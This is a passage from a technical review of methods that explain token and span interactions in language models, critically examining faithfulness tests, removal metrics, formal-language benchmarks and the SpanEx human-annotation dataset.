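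All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words. Interactions among more than two thirds of the words were initially the least stable and hardly improved. Qin and colleagues find this unexpected and suggest that models have difficulty learning stable complex patterns. But if the scores for large sets of words consist mostly of accumulated error, better training wouldn't stabilise them. Rounding could contribute to this error, because the study's models ran with 16-bit numbers, which round a value near 10 to the nearest 0.008. An AND interaction among 13 words adds and subtracts 8,192 outputs, so rounding could shift it by roughly 0.2 if the outputs are near 10.

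The sensitivity formula also gives a lot of weight to weak interactions. A change from 0.11 to −0.01 scores 2, the same as a change from 1 to −1. The researchers tested 16 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.20, and the ranking of the models barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend much on the cut-off, but it doesn't show that the high scores reflect important changes in any of the models.

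Comparisons between models are also harder because the models used different mask tokens. Llama-2 and Mistral models used a token for unknown words. Most Qwen models used the marker that ends a document, but Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B used one meant for padding images. The comparison of sizes within Qwen3 therefore mixes two kinds of masking. Qin and colleagues argue that mask tokens remove a word's meaning without creating unnatural inputs, but this is doubtful for a model that never saw such a token in the middle of a question during training.

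The researchers repeated the comparisons on open-ended tasks from the Dolly-15k dataset and with paraphrased and reordered prompts, and found that the four factors had the same effects. These tests make it less likely that the results are specific to multiple-choice questions, though they use the same method to extract interactions.

### Interactions during fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of interaction to study why supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of desired answers, sometimes helps and sometimes harms large models. They fine-tuned four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B) on a dataset of emotions in text, the two Qwen models on legal reasoning, and Gemma-3-4B on general instructions. In each of the seven runs, they masked a sample of the words in each prompt and tracked the interactions during training.

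They sort the interactions into three types. Removed interactions were present before training and are gone at a later point, preserved interactions were present throughout, and newly emerged interactions make up the rest. Two measures are meant to show whether an interaction is useful or noise. The first is the share of the total strength that belongs to interactions another language model also has, with the same sign. The second measures how far positive and negative interactions cancel:

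$$\rho = \frac{\left|\sum_S I_S\right|}{\sum_S |I_S|}$$

If all the interactions have the same sign, ρ is 100 percent, and if they cancel completely, it is 0.

Most of the interactions that fine-tuning removed disappeared within about the first 1,000 training steps. These interactions mostly involved many words, almost none appeared in another model, and their effects nearly cancelled out. The preserved interactions involved few words, and in most cases more than half of their strength was shared with another model. A few new interactions appeared early and looked about as reliable as the preserved ones. Many more appeared later, involved many words and cancelled each other out, while the gap between training and test loss widened. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning briefly removes noise and then mostly overfits.

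However, cancellation is a weak sign of noise. In the running example, the seven AND interactions add up to 3 and their absolute values add up to 23, so ρ is only 13 percent even though the model has no noise. OR interactions wouldn't avoid this problem, because if every AND and OR interaction were positive, unmasking a word could never lower the output. Any model in which a word can both raise and lower the output therefore needs interactions of both signs.

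Zhang and colleagues offer three results to show that the preserved interactions are the main basis for the model's predictions. They cancel less, contribute more on average, and predict the right answer better when used alone. But all three results depend on the sum of the interactions, so they amount to one piece of evidence. ρ is the absolute value of the sum divided by the total strength, the average contribution is the sum divided by the number of interactions, and the predicted probability comes from treating the sum as log-odds. If the removed interactions add up to nearly zero, their average contribution will be close to zero and the predicted probability close to 50 percent.

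The three types may also partly reflect selection. An interaction counts as preserved only if it appears at every measurement. A strong interaction can change a little and stay on the list, while a weak one near the cut-off may disappear and return because of small errors. Preserved interactions would then look stronger and more reliable even if training had changed nothing important. This is a serious possibility because most interactions in the prompt-sensitivity study changed considerably after trivial edits to a template, without any training. Measuring how many interactions appear and disappear in an untrained copy under different templates would provide a baseline.

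Random error doesn't easily explain the timing, though, because a constant error rate would not remove most interactions early on and then add many new ones as test performance worsened. The models' outputs on masked texts evidently change in some way during training, whether or not the individual interactions are real patterns.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using interactions to decide when to stop training. They acknowledge that extracting interactions exactly takes an exponential number of runs, but say that a small set of important words is enough to track the overall distribution. Developers can already watch for a widening gap between training and test loss, which takes much less computation, so interactions would be worth using only if they revealed overfitting earlier or more reliably.

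## Testing faithfulness

Researchers can't directly observe whether a network combined the words that an explanation links, so they test explanations indirectly. Some remove the words that an explanation names and measure how the prediction changes. Others train a model on a task with known rules and check whether the explanation recovers those rules.

### Removal measures

Suppose a model predicts the label ŷ for a text x, and e<sub>k</sub> contains all the words in the k highest-ranked parts of an explanation. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of ŷ falls without e<sub>k</sub>, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only e<sub>k</sub> remains:

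$$\text{Comp}_k = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus e_k), \qquad \text{Suff}_k = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid e_k)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. Both depend on k, so researchers often average them over several values. For comprehensiveness, this gives the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Comp}_k$$

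The curve shows how the probability changes as more parts disappear, and an early, steep fall leaves a large area above it. The same average works for sufficiency. Post-hoc accuracy is the share of M texts that keep their predicted label when the model sees only the top k parts:

$$\text{PHA}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y(e_k^{(m)}) = \hat y(x^{(m)})\bigr]$$

In an invented example, the full phrase "never fails to impress" has a 95 percent probability of being positive. Here are the results when an explanation consists of a single pair.

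| Pair | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 0 | 0.22 |
| never, impress | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| fails, impress | 0.68 | 0.83 |

"Never" and "fails" have the strongest interaction under all three Shapley indices and the best sufficiency score. But their comprehensiveness is 0, because removing both leaves "impress", which is as positive alone as the whole phrase. Removing only one of them would reverse the prediction.

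### Results for the Louvain method

Ray Choudhury and colleagues applied these measures to the top three span pairs from their Louvain method, using their six BERT and RoBERTa models. They compared the pairs with two baselines, one that chose both spans at random and one that took a span from human annotations and paired it with a random span.

The Louvain pairs had significantly higher post-hoc accuracy than the baselines and slightly better sufficiency, but the baselines did much better on comprehensiveness. The researchers conclude that their explanations are often sufficient but not always comprehensive, and describe their success as modest.

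The comprehensiveness result looks bad for the method, because removing partly or wholly random spans hurt the predictions more than removing the spans meant to explain them. This could easily happen if the explanations contain the wrong words, since the method uses top-layer attention weights that don't affect the classifier. But the double negative shows that a correct pair can also have low comprehensiveness, so the result doesn't prove that the explanations are wrong.

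### Matching the number of words

Three span pairs may contain a dozen words or more, and removing more words usually changes a prediction more. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore divide their scores by the number of tokens they perturb. This makes comparisons fairer, but it assumes that effects grow in proportion to length, and they can't keep doing so because a probability can't fall below zero. If removing two words lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.35, the drop is 0.30 per word. If removing ten words lowers it to 0.05, the drop is only 0.09 per word, although the longer explanation covers more of what the model used. For sufficiency, where lower scores are better, dividing by a larger number makes an explanation look better.

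To match lengths before removing anything, Sun and colleagues count the tokens in the top k span pairs, then take as many single tokens or token pairs as needed to reach the same number. They also count changed predictions instead of averaging changes in probability. This approach seems better, though it still puts spans at a disadvantage. For example, the pair "are running" and "are walking" counts as four words, but two of them are "are", which makes the phrases easier to read but may contribute nothing to the prediction.

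### Normalised perturbation curves

Even at equal lengths, the range of possible scores depends on the model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with two formulas that have four inputs, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_{\text{OR}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_{\text{AND}} = 0.7\,(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \land x_4)$$

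The OR model and the AND model both output 1 when all the inputs are present. Across all 24 orders of removing the inputs, AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6 for the OR model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the AND model. The worst explanation of the AND model therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness than the best explanation of the OR model, only because their inputs interact differently.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest values possible for the same model and text:

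$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Trying every order of removing words takes too long for most texts, so Edin and colleagues estimate the limits with beam search, which extends only the most promising orders at each step. For BERT, this took about a minute for 100 words and ten minutes for 512 tokens. A beam of five orders was enough for most datasets, but news classification needed 1,000. They suspect that interactions are the reason, because some words have to be removed together before the prediction changes.

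The tests covered twelve models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the upper limit was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a raw score of 0.25 could be excellent or poor depending on the model. Normalisation often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. For comprehensiveness on news articles, the correlation between the model rankings before and after normalisation was only 0.25. The ranking of explanation methods within a model changed much less, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Normalisation would therefore probably not change the result that random spans beat Louvain pairs on comprehensiveness.

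Normalisation also doesn't make AOPC suitable for pairs, because a correct list of interactions can still score lower for including both halves of a conjunction. In the AND model, removing x₁ already disables the first pair, so removing x₂ next has no effect. The best order starts with one input from each pair. An explanation that correctly identifies both pairs has an AOPC of 0.85 when each pair is removed whole, or 0.73 after normalisation. The equivalent explanation of the OR model scores a perfect 1.

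### Unnatural texts

Removal tests also measure how a model reacts to damaged text, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy are especially affected because they leave only a few fragments of the input. If an NLI model tends to answer "contradiction" when given fragments, any explanation of a "contradiction" prediction will look sufficient.

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) reports separate scores for deleting and masking words, which at least shows whether the conclusion depends on which method is used. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that replacing words with other words is also a problem, because the replacements may not fit the rest of the input.

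Comparing an explanation with random spans helps because both leave incomplete text, but the comparison may still be unfair if one text looks more natural than the other. "Two women" and "two men" resemble a very short NLI example, while "are" and "two" do not. This difference could account for some of the Louvain method's advantage in post-hoc accuracy.

### Testing the pairs

The most serious problem with removal tests is that they reduce an explanation to a set of words. An explanation that links "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking" names the same four words as one that links "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men". Removing all four gives both explanations the same score, even though only the first identifies the right contrasts. When Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they also removed the chosen words or sentences as one set.

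Removing one pair of words at a time distinguishes the two explanations, but it can rank the wrong one higher. Suppose a model's contradiction score is 2 for the contrast between "women" and "men" plus 1 for the contrast between "running" and "walking", and each contrast counts only when both of its words are present. The full text scores 3. Removing "women" and "men" lowers the score by 2, while removing "women" and "walking" breaks both contrasts and lowers it by 3. "Women" and "walking" therefore score higher on comprehensiveness, even though they don't interact. Sufficiency ranks the pairs correctly, because "women" and "men" alone score 2, while "women" and "walking" alone score 0.

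The Louvain pairs also combined good sufficiency with poor comprehensiveness, so they may be better than their comprehensiveness suggests, but this pattern isn't enough to show that they are right.

A direct test would remove the two words separately and then together. In the example, this gives the following scores.

| Pair | Without the first word | Without the second word | Without both | Second difference |
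|---|---|---|---|---|
| women, men | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| running, walking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| women, walking | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| running, men | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second differences identify the correct pairs. To test an explanation, researchers could compare its pairs with pairs made by swapping partners among the same words. This keeps the importance of the individual words constant, so a better result must come from the pairing. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with some other words masked, in case a second contrast hides the interaction.

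*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, as one condition of faithfulness, that an explanation's scores predict the effects of a chosen set of interventions within a stated tolerance. For pairs of tokens or spans, those interventions should include removing each one separately and removing both together. Surrogate R² on random masks is a related test, but accurate scores for single words can account for most of the R².

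Edin and colleagues show why single-token scores can fail a faithfulness test. When both inputs to a model that computes x₁ OR x₂ are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so each should score 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores should also add up to 1. Two token scores can't meet both conditions, but adding a score for the pair solves the problem.

Janizek and colleagues came close to a direct test of pairing with their simulated data. The target was a sum of 20 interactions among 10 numerical inputs, and their benchmark removed interactions instead of inputs. Each input took part in four interactions on average, so a method couldn't succeed just by finding the important inputs. They also checked that the scores of Integrated Hessians changed when they randomised the network or its data. These checks are useful, but the benchmark could remove an interaction cleanly only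 because the researchers had constructed the data. To remove one from a sentence, they would have to edit words.

### Realistic edits

Ye and colleagues edited words instead of masking them, because masking part of a question often makes it nonsensical. One of their questions, from the dataset HotpotQA, is whether the astronauts Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts were both from Germany. In the accompanying text, one is described as German and the other as French. The researchers changed these two words to create four versions of the text, one for each combination of nationalities.

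Researchers made edited versions of the text for 50 yes-or-no questions and recorded whether a RoBERTa model changed its answer in any version. They then tried to predict whether the answer would change from the explanation of the original text alone. If the words they planned to edit had a high total score, they predicted a change.

| Method | What it scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | nothing | 52% |
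| Archipelago | pairs | 56% |
| All-at-once attention attribution | pairs | 66% |
| LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients | single tokens | 72% each |
| Layer-wise attention attribution | pairs | 84% |

The researchers suggest that the best pair method won because the task depends on interactions. But two of the three pair methods did worse than the best token methods, so scoring pairs isn't enough. The gap between 84 and 72 percent also amounts to only six questions, and the researchers chose each method's threshold to give the highest accuracy on those same questions. The best pair method led by less in their other tests, with 78 percent to 76 on questions that require two linked facts, and 70 percent to 68 on 276 questions from SQuAD with distracting sentences added.

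These results also don't show whether a method paired the right words. For pair methods, Ye and colleagues added up every score that involved an edited word, so a link between "German" and "French" counted the same as a link between "German" and an irrelevant word. The higher accuracy of layer-wise attribution therefore shows only that it found words whose replacement mattered.

The four versions of each text would allow a better test. A model that checks whether both astronauts are German should answer yes in only one version. If its output is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A model that uses only one nationality also changes its answer, but its second difference is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Researchers could compute the second difference for all 50 questions and check whether pair scores predict it.

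### Formal languages

Another way to test pairing is to use a task whose rules determine the correct pairs, such as the bracket language of Jumelet and Zuidema, which has round and square brackets. The researchers trained small networks to separate valid strings from slightly altered ones, in this language and two others:

- In the identity language, the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random. The correct pair is the first two symbols.
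- In the palindrome language, the second half mirrors the first, using a separate set of symbols. Each symbol's correct partner is its mirror image.

Strings had at most 20 symbols, and the main results come from LSTMs with a single layer and 20 hidden units. Small transformers gave similar results. For each correct pair of tokens i and j, the researchers ranked all the tokens by their interaction with i and recorded the rank of j. In a string of N tokens, the average relative rank is

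$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\frac{R_i(j)}{N-1}$$

where P is the set of correct pairs and R<sub>i</sub>(j) runs from 0 for the weakest interaction to N − 1 for the strongest. Random scores give about 0.5.

The table shows results for replacing removed symbols either with zeros or with symbols from randomly chosen valid strings. Group Ablation, a simple method, scores a pair by the change in output when both tokens are removed.

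| Method | Identity, zeros | Identity, valid strings | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, valid strings | Palindromes, zeros | Palindromes, valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
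| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The choice of replacement often mattered more than the choice of method. With zeros as replacements, most methods scored near chance on brackets and palindromes. With symbols drawn from valid strings, both Shapley indices did well on all three languages. On brackets, they reached 0.99 when the replacements came from strings that fit the remaining symbols, nearly matching the perfect score from swapping bracket types.

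Archipelago and Integrated Hessians were much less reliable. When the replacements came from invalid strings, Archipelago reached a perfect 1.00 on the identity language, but Integrated Hessians fell to 0.31. Neither recovered the pairs perfectly in the other two languages, whichever replacement was used. The plain Hessian, which needs no replacement, scored 0.93 on the identity language and 0.41 on brackets.

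Part of Archipelago's difficulty may come from the task. One mismatch anywhere makes a bracket string invalid, so every bracket interacts with every other. Suppose the output is 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones, and removing a bracket means replacing it with one of the other type. In an otherwise intact string, a matched pair has a second difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, and any other pair has 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Archipelago merges interacting pairs that share a token, so it could easily put the whole string into one group.

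Group Ablation doesn't measure non-additivity, since it would give most pairs a nonzero score even in a model that only adds fixed weights. It does well on brackets because changing both halves of a matched pair keeps the string valid, while changing any other two brackets doesn't. The correct pair therefore causes the smallest drop, and the ranking presumably accounts for this. So a high score on this test shows that a method found the right partners in these languages, but not that it measures interactions in general.

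A model could reach 100 percent accuracy on brackets by counting, although Jumelet and Zuidema argue that it would need the grammar. Each invalid string has one altered bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. The LSTM probably did learn to match brackets, but the evidence for this comes from the Shapley interaction index, one of the methods under test. In the string "()()", a counting model would treat the two closing brackets alike, so the first bracket would interact equally with both, and the index could hardly have reached 1.00.

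### From artificial languages to English

In their English test of RoBERTa-base, Jumelet and Zuidema counted grammatically linked words as the correct pairs. They used only sentences of up to 14 tokens so that they could compute Shapley scores exactly. They replaced the tokens they removed with zeros, a padding token, or words sampled from a corpus of books, either one at a time or together.

| Method | Zeros | Padding | Sampled one at a time | Sampled together |
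|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.58 | 0.52 | – | – |

When symbols were sampled together, Group Ablation scored 0.94 on brackets and 1.00 on palindromes in the artificial languages, but it performed at chance here.

The researchers call this failure to carry over the "attribution generalisation problem". They point out that RoBERTa may use grammatical links less than they expected, and that the English test can't distinguish between these explanations.

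Scores around 0.75 are also less impressive than they look, because grammatically linked words tend to be close together. In one of the paper's examples, "I mixed the sugar into the butter", ranking words by closeness alone would give an average relative rank of about 0.7. Group Ablation scored 0.93 on this sentence, which closeness alone doesn't explain. But its average of 0.76 over all sentences needs to be compared with the average for a distance-only ranking.

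In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) ran a test in which the correct token pairs were known. They trained a BERT model to predict how many nouns two English sentences share, so the correct pairs are identical nouns. The model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts on new sentences.

The test compared three ways of scoring pairs. The first used the similarity of the words' embeddings, which doesn't explain the prediction. The second multiplied second derivatives by the inputs. The third, BiLRP, traces each number in a sentence's final vector back to the words and combines the results for the two sentences. BiLRP's scores matched the correct pairs best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.67 for embeddings and 0.62 for second derivatives.

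BiLRP was the most accurate, but the simple embedding method was not far behind, since a repeated word usually has similar embeddings each time it appears. The embedding method's main mistake was linking repeated words that weren't nouns. Second derivatives did worse than embeddings here, although they had clearly beaten simple baselines in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), which used a similarity model with hand-written rules. This is another case where success on an artificial model didn't carry over to a transformer.

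The noun test checks the pairing on ordinary sentences. Vasileiou and Eberle's second test uses real similarity models but doesn't check the pairing, because it adds up each word's pair scores before ranking the words. BiLRP also works only on models that encode two texts separately and then compare their vectors, while the NLI models used for the Louvain results process both texts together.

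## Agreement with human readers

Ray Choudhury and colleagues built a dataset called SpanEx to find out how people connect two texts. It contains 7,071 examples, 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia. For each example, three professional annotators saw both texts and the correct label, and linked spans in one text to spans in the other to account for the label.

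### Spans and relations

The annotators marked spans at two levels. A high-level span is the longest run of words, short of the whole text, that has its own meaning and a counterpart in the other text. A low-level span is the shortest such run. The annotators also named the relation between the spans in each pair, such as hypernymy, where one expression is more general than the other.

| Relation | Premise | Hypothesis | Role |
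|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | two young children | two kids | can occur with any label |
| Antonym | one tan girl | a boy | contradiction only, which needs at least one |
| Hypernym in the hypothesis | French dinner | dinner | supports entailment |
| Hypernym in the premise | a couple | two married people | supports neutral |
| Unmatched span in the hypothesis | – | to catch a stick | supports neutral |

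The direction of a hypernym matters because every French dinner is a dinner, but not every couple is married. In fact checking, the evidence serves as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

In one example, the premise is "Two women are running", the hypothesis is "Two men are walking", and the label is contradiction. At the high level, an annotator marks "Two women" and "Two men" as antonyms, along with "are running" and "are walking". At the low level, the antonyms are "women" and "men", and "running" and "walking". The annotator can skip the word "Two" because the researchers added exact matches automatically.

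If the hypothesis were "Two women are running a marathon", the label would be neutral. The annotator would then mark "are running" in the premise as a hypernym, because it is the more general phrase. The researchers sent back any annotations that broke the rules for the label.

### How far the annotators agreed

The table shows the share of span pairs that all three annotators marked and the share that only one marked. An exact match requires two annotators' spans to be identical, while a relaxed match requires them only to overlap by at least one token in each text.

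| Dataset and level | Exact, all three | Exact, only one | Relaxed, all three | Relaxed, only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, high | 24% | 52% | 65% | 11% |
| SNLI, low | 11% | 54% | 20% | 45% |
| FEVER, high | 33% | 47% | 68% | 17% |
| FEVER, low | 15% | 61% | 33% | 44% |

At the high level, the annotators disagreed mostly about where a phrase begins and ends. The relaxed measure is lenient, though, because two annotations match if they share even the word "a" in each text.

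Low-level spans are usually one word, so boundaries can't explain much of the disagreement there. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the annotators' choices complement each other. A single conflict is enough for a contradiction, so one annotator might mark "women" and "men" while another marks "running" and "walking", and both pairs would be good reasons. One annotator may also have marked some pairs that the other two overlooked.

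Agreement was lowest on the relations that distinguish the labels. In FEVER, all three annotators marked the same 4,730 high-level pairs, but 4,412 of these were synonyms, which can occur with any label. Without synonyms, the share of exact matches among all three falls from 33 to 6.5 percent.

When all three annotators marked the same pair, they usually gave it the same relation. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.71 and 0.92 for exact matches. But kappa doesn't correct for the fact that the annotators knew the label, which ruled out some of the answers. For an entailment example, they could choose only between a synonym and a hypernym in the hypothesis.

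Annotators who choose the label themselves don't agree much on which words to highlight either. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected at least ten annotations for each of 122 NLI examples. Agreement among annotators who chose the same label was only 0.25 to 0.31 on a similar scale. This may be partly because the interface made it easy to highlight whole clauses.

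Two people can also pick the same words for different reasons. In one of these examples, the premise is about being sick of winter and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator chose contradiction because the premise names a different season, and another because someone who hates dead plants in winter probably loves summer. SpanEx would record both as a contrast between "winter" and "summer". *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) describes a similar case in which three annotators chose contradiction using different kinds of reasoning.

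In another example, three people highlighted only "metaphor" and "simile" but chose three different labels, because they disagreed about how the two concepts are related. This is a good reason to record the relation as well as the pair of words, as SpanEx does.

### Do models depend on the same pairs?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues treated the human annotations as an explanation and tested whether these were faithful to the same six BERT and RoBERTa models they used for the Louvain method. They applied the removal measures to the spans of one relation at a time and again divided the scores by the number of tokens affected. The baselines were also random pairs and half-random pairs, which combine one human-marked span with a random phrase from the other text.

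The clearest result is for contradictions in SNLI. Removing low-level antonyms gave a comprehensiveness score of 0.215 per token, compared with 0.043 for random pairs, 0.049 for half-random pairs and 0.009 for low-level synonyms. For neutral examples, low-level hypernyms in the premise scored 0.105, about three times either baseline.

The baselines may have been too easy to beat at the low level. The detailed results list them only at the high level, where spans are several words long, and dividing by length tends to favour short spans.

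Ray Choudhury and colleagues also ranked the relations for every combination of dataset, label, level and measure, producing 36 rankings. A relation that people would expect to matter for the label came first in 64 percent of them, elsewhere in the upper half in 31 percent and lower in 5 percent. For sufficiency, the lowest score ranks first.

Entailment and neutral examples each have two expected relations, and the researchers counted a ranking as a success if either came first. A random order would therefore succeed in about 30 percent of the rankings. The actual rate of 64 percent is clearly better, but the 36 rankings are far from independent because they use the same models and overlapping texts. An expected relation came first in 14 of the 18 low-level rankings but only 9 of the 18 high-level ones, which also include the two baselines.

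### Entailment and long spans

Entailment in SNLI is the main exception. On comprehensiveness, half-random pairs scored 0.076, higher than low-level hypernyms in the hypothesis (0.058) and synonyms (0.043). A model that compares the texts correctly could also produce this result, so it does not necessarily indicate a failure.

Suppose the premise is "Two kids are running" and the hypothesis is "Two children are running". Removing "kids" and "children" leaves two identical texts, so the hypothesis still follows. Removing "kids" and the "running" in the hypothesis leaves "Two are running" and "Two children are", and nothing in the premise supports "children". Removing one word from a matching pair can therefore weaken the entailment more than removing both. Sufficiency and post-hoc accuracy don't have this problem, and both ranked an expected relation first for entailment in SNLI at both levels.

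The other exception is high-level spans in fact checking. For claims that the evidence refutes, antonyms came third out of eight on comprehensiveness, behind half-random pairs. High-level antonym spans in FEVER average 6.5 tokens, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that many of the words in them are unnecessary. Unnecessary words would lower a per-token score, but random phrases of the same length should contain at least as many. The explanation is therefore most plausible if the random phrases were shorter. They may have been, because the researchers drew their lengths from the annotations, and high-level synonyms in FEVER average only 2.5 tokens.

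### Annotator agreement and model accuracy

Removing a pair had a larger effect when more annotators had marked it. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models share humans' inductive biases, meaning they tend to learn the same kinds of patterns. A simpler explanation is that some conflicts are obvious. If a text contrasts "dead" with "alive", three people will notice and nearly any competent classifier will respond to it, however it works inside. Pairs that only one person marked probably also include more mistakes and minor details.

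The two cased versions of BERT, which distinguish capital letters, depended less on the expected pairs in FEVER than the other models did. They also did poorly on the annotated examples, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of 68.9 and 46.8 percent, compared with 86.2 and 87.2 percent on the full test set. The researchers see this as further evidence that good models reason as the annotators do.

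But the link is partly built into the measure, which tracks the probability of whatever label the model predicted. If a model wrongly predicts that the evidence supports a claim, removing the conflict between them will hardly make that prediction less likely. Wrong predictions therefore lower the score for antonyms. The paper also doesn't explain the sharp fall in accuracy, which is odd for a random sample of the test set, although the sample leaves out claims that need several evidence sentences.

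### Shortcuts

A model can depend on the words that people marked without comparing the premise with the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "A man plays guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is on the stage". Annotators would mark "A man" and "Nobody" as antonyms. A model that ignores the premise might predict contradiction because "nobody" is common in contradictions. Removing the pair would change its prediction, so the model would appear to agree with the annotators.

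Both datasets contain such shortcuts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier could correctly label a large part of SNLI without seeing the premise. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), BERT reached 72 percent accuracy from the hypothesis alone. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top clues to contradiction in SNLI hypotheses. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa reached 61.5 percent on FEVER from the claim alone and 88.9 percent with the evidence.

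Ray Choudhury and colleagues controlled for this with a version of their half-random baseline that keeps the marked span in the hypothesis and replaces its partner in the premise with a random phrase. A model that reads only the hypothesis should react to this baseline about as strongly as to the real pair. They report similar trends with this version, which suggests that the models used the premise, at least for contradictions in SNLI. However, a random phrase is often unimportant, so the result shows that both marked words matter but doesn't show that the model combined them.

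A stricter test would use examples that a model can't solve from one text. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) uses two suitable datasets. One is a hard subset of SNLI with fewer clues in the hypothesis. The other is FEVER-Symmetric, which was designed so that the claim alone doesn't reveal the label. If the models still depended on the marked pairs on these examples, shortcuts would be a much less likely explanation.

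### What overlap with annotations measures

Researchers can also use SpanEx to score machine-generated explanations by how much they overlap with human ones. This is a different test because it doesn't change the model's input. It can favour the wrong method when used to judge faithfulness.

Suppose a model classifies 100 contradictions correctly but uses only the hypothesis in 40 of them. A perfectly faithful method should report a conflict between the premise and the hypothesis in at most 60 cases. Another method could look up opposites in a dictionary, without using the model, and match the annotators nearly every time. It would get a higher overlap score even though it explains nothing about the model.

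In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of explanations or correct labels provided by people. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they wouldn't need the explanation. A method should also be able to explain wrong predictions. SpanEx can't be used to test this, because its annotators justified only the correct label.

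It's also doubtful that the annotations show how people decide, although Ray Choudhury and colleagues assume they do. Jiang and colleagues point out that an annotator's explanation of a label someone else chose may not reflect the annotator's own decision process. When they collected new labels for 12 examples on which earlier annotators had been unanimous, some people chose different labels and gave legitimate reasons. Even people's explanations of their own choices can be unreliable. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. SpanEx is better understood as a record of how people justify a given label.

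Faithful explanations can still look natural to people. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) compared highlights obtained from large language models in two ways, by computing attribution scores and by asking the model which words mattered. Attribution scores were generally closer to human highlights and more faithful. The study could establish this only because it measured human agreement and faithfulness separately. Ray Choudhury and colleagues leave the study of span pairs in generative models to future work.

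### Human annotations as a check on readability

Overlap with human annotations is much more convincing as a measure of readability. The Louvain method found both "ocean waves" and "beach" and "feeling" and "is". Removal tests might favour either pair, but only the first means anything to a reader. SpanEx annotators had to choose spans that make sense on their own and have a recognisable relation, so a method that matches them produces phrases people can use. The two levels of annotation also help diagnose errors, because a method that finds the low-level pairs but misses the high-level ones has found the right words but not the complete phrases.

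All three annotators marked the same low-level pair in only 11 to 15 percent of cases, so no method could match all of them every time. A fairer evaluation would accept a match with any annotator and compare the result with how often one annotator's pairs match those of the other two.

Overlap is also only an indirect measure of whether people understand an explanation. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) tests this more directly by asking people to predict the label from the selected words alone and to say how readable those words are.

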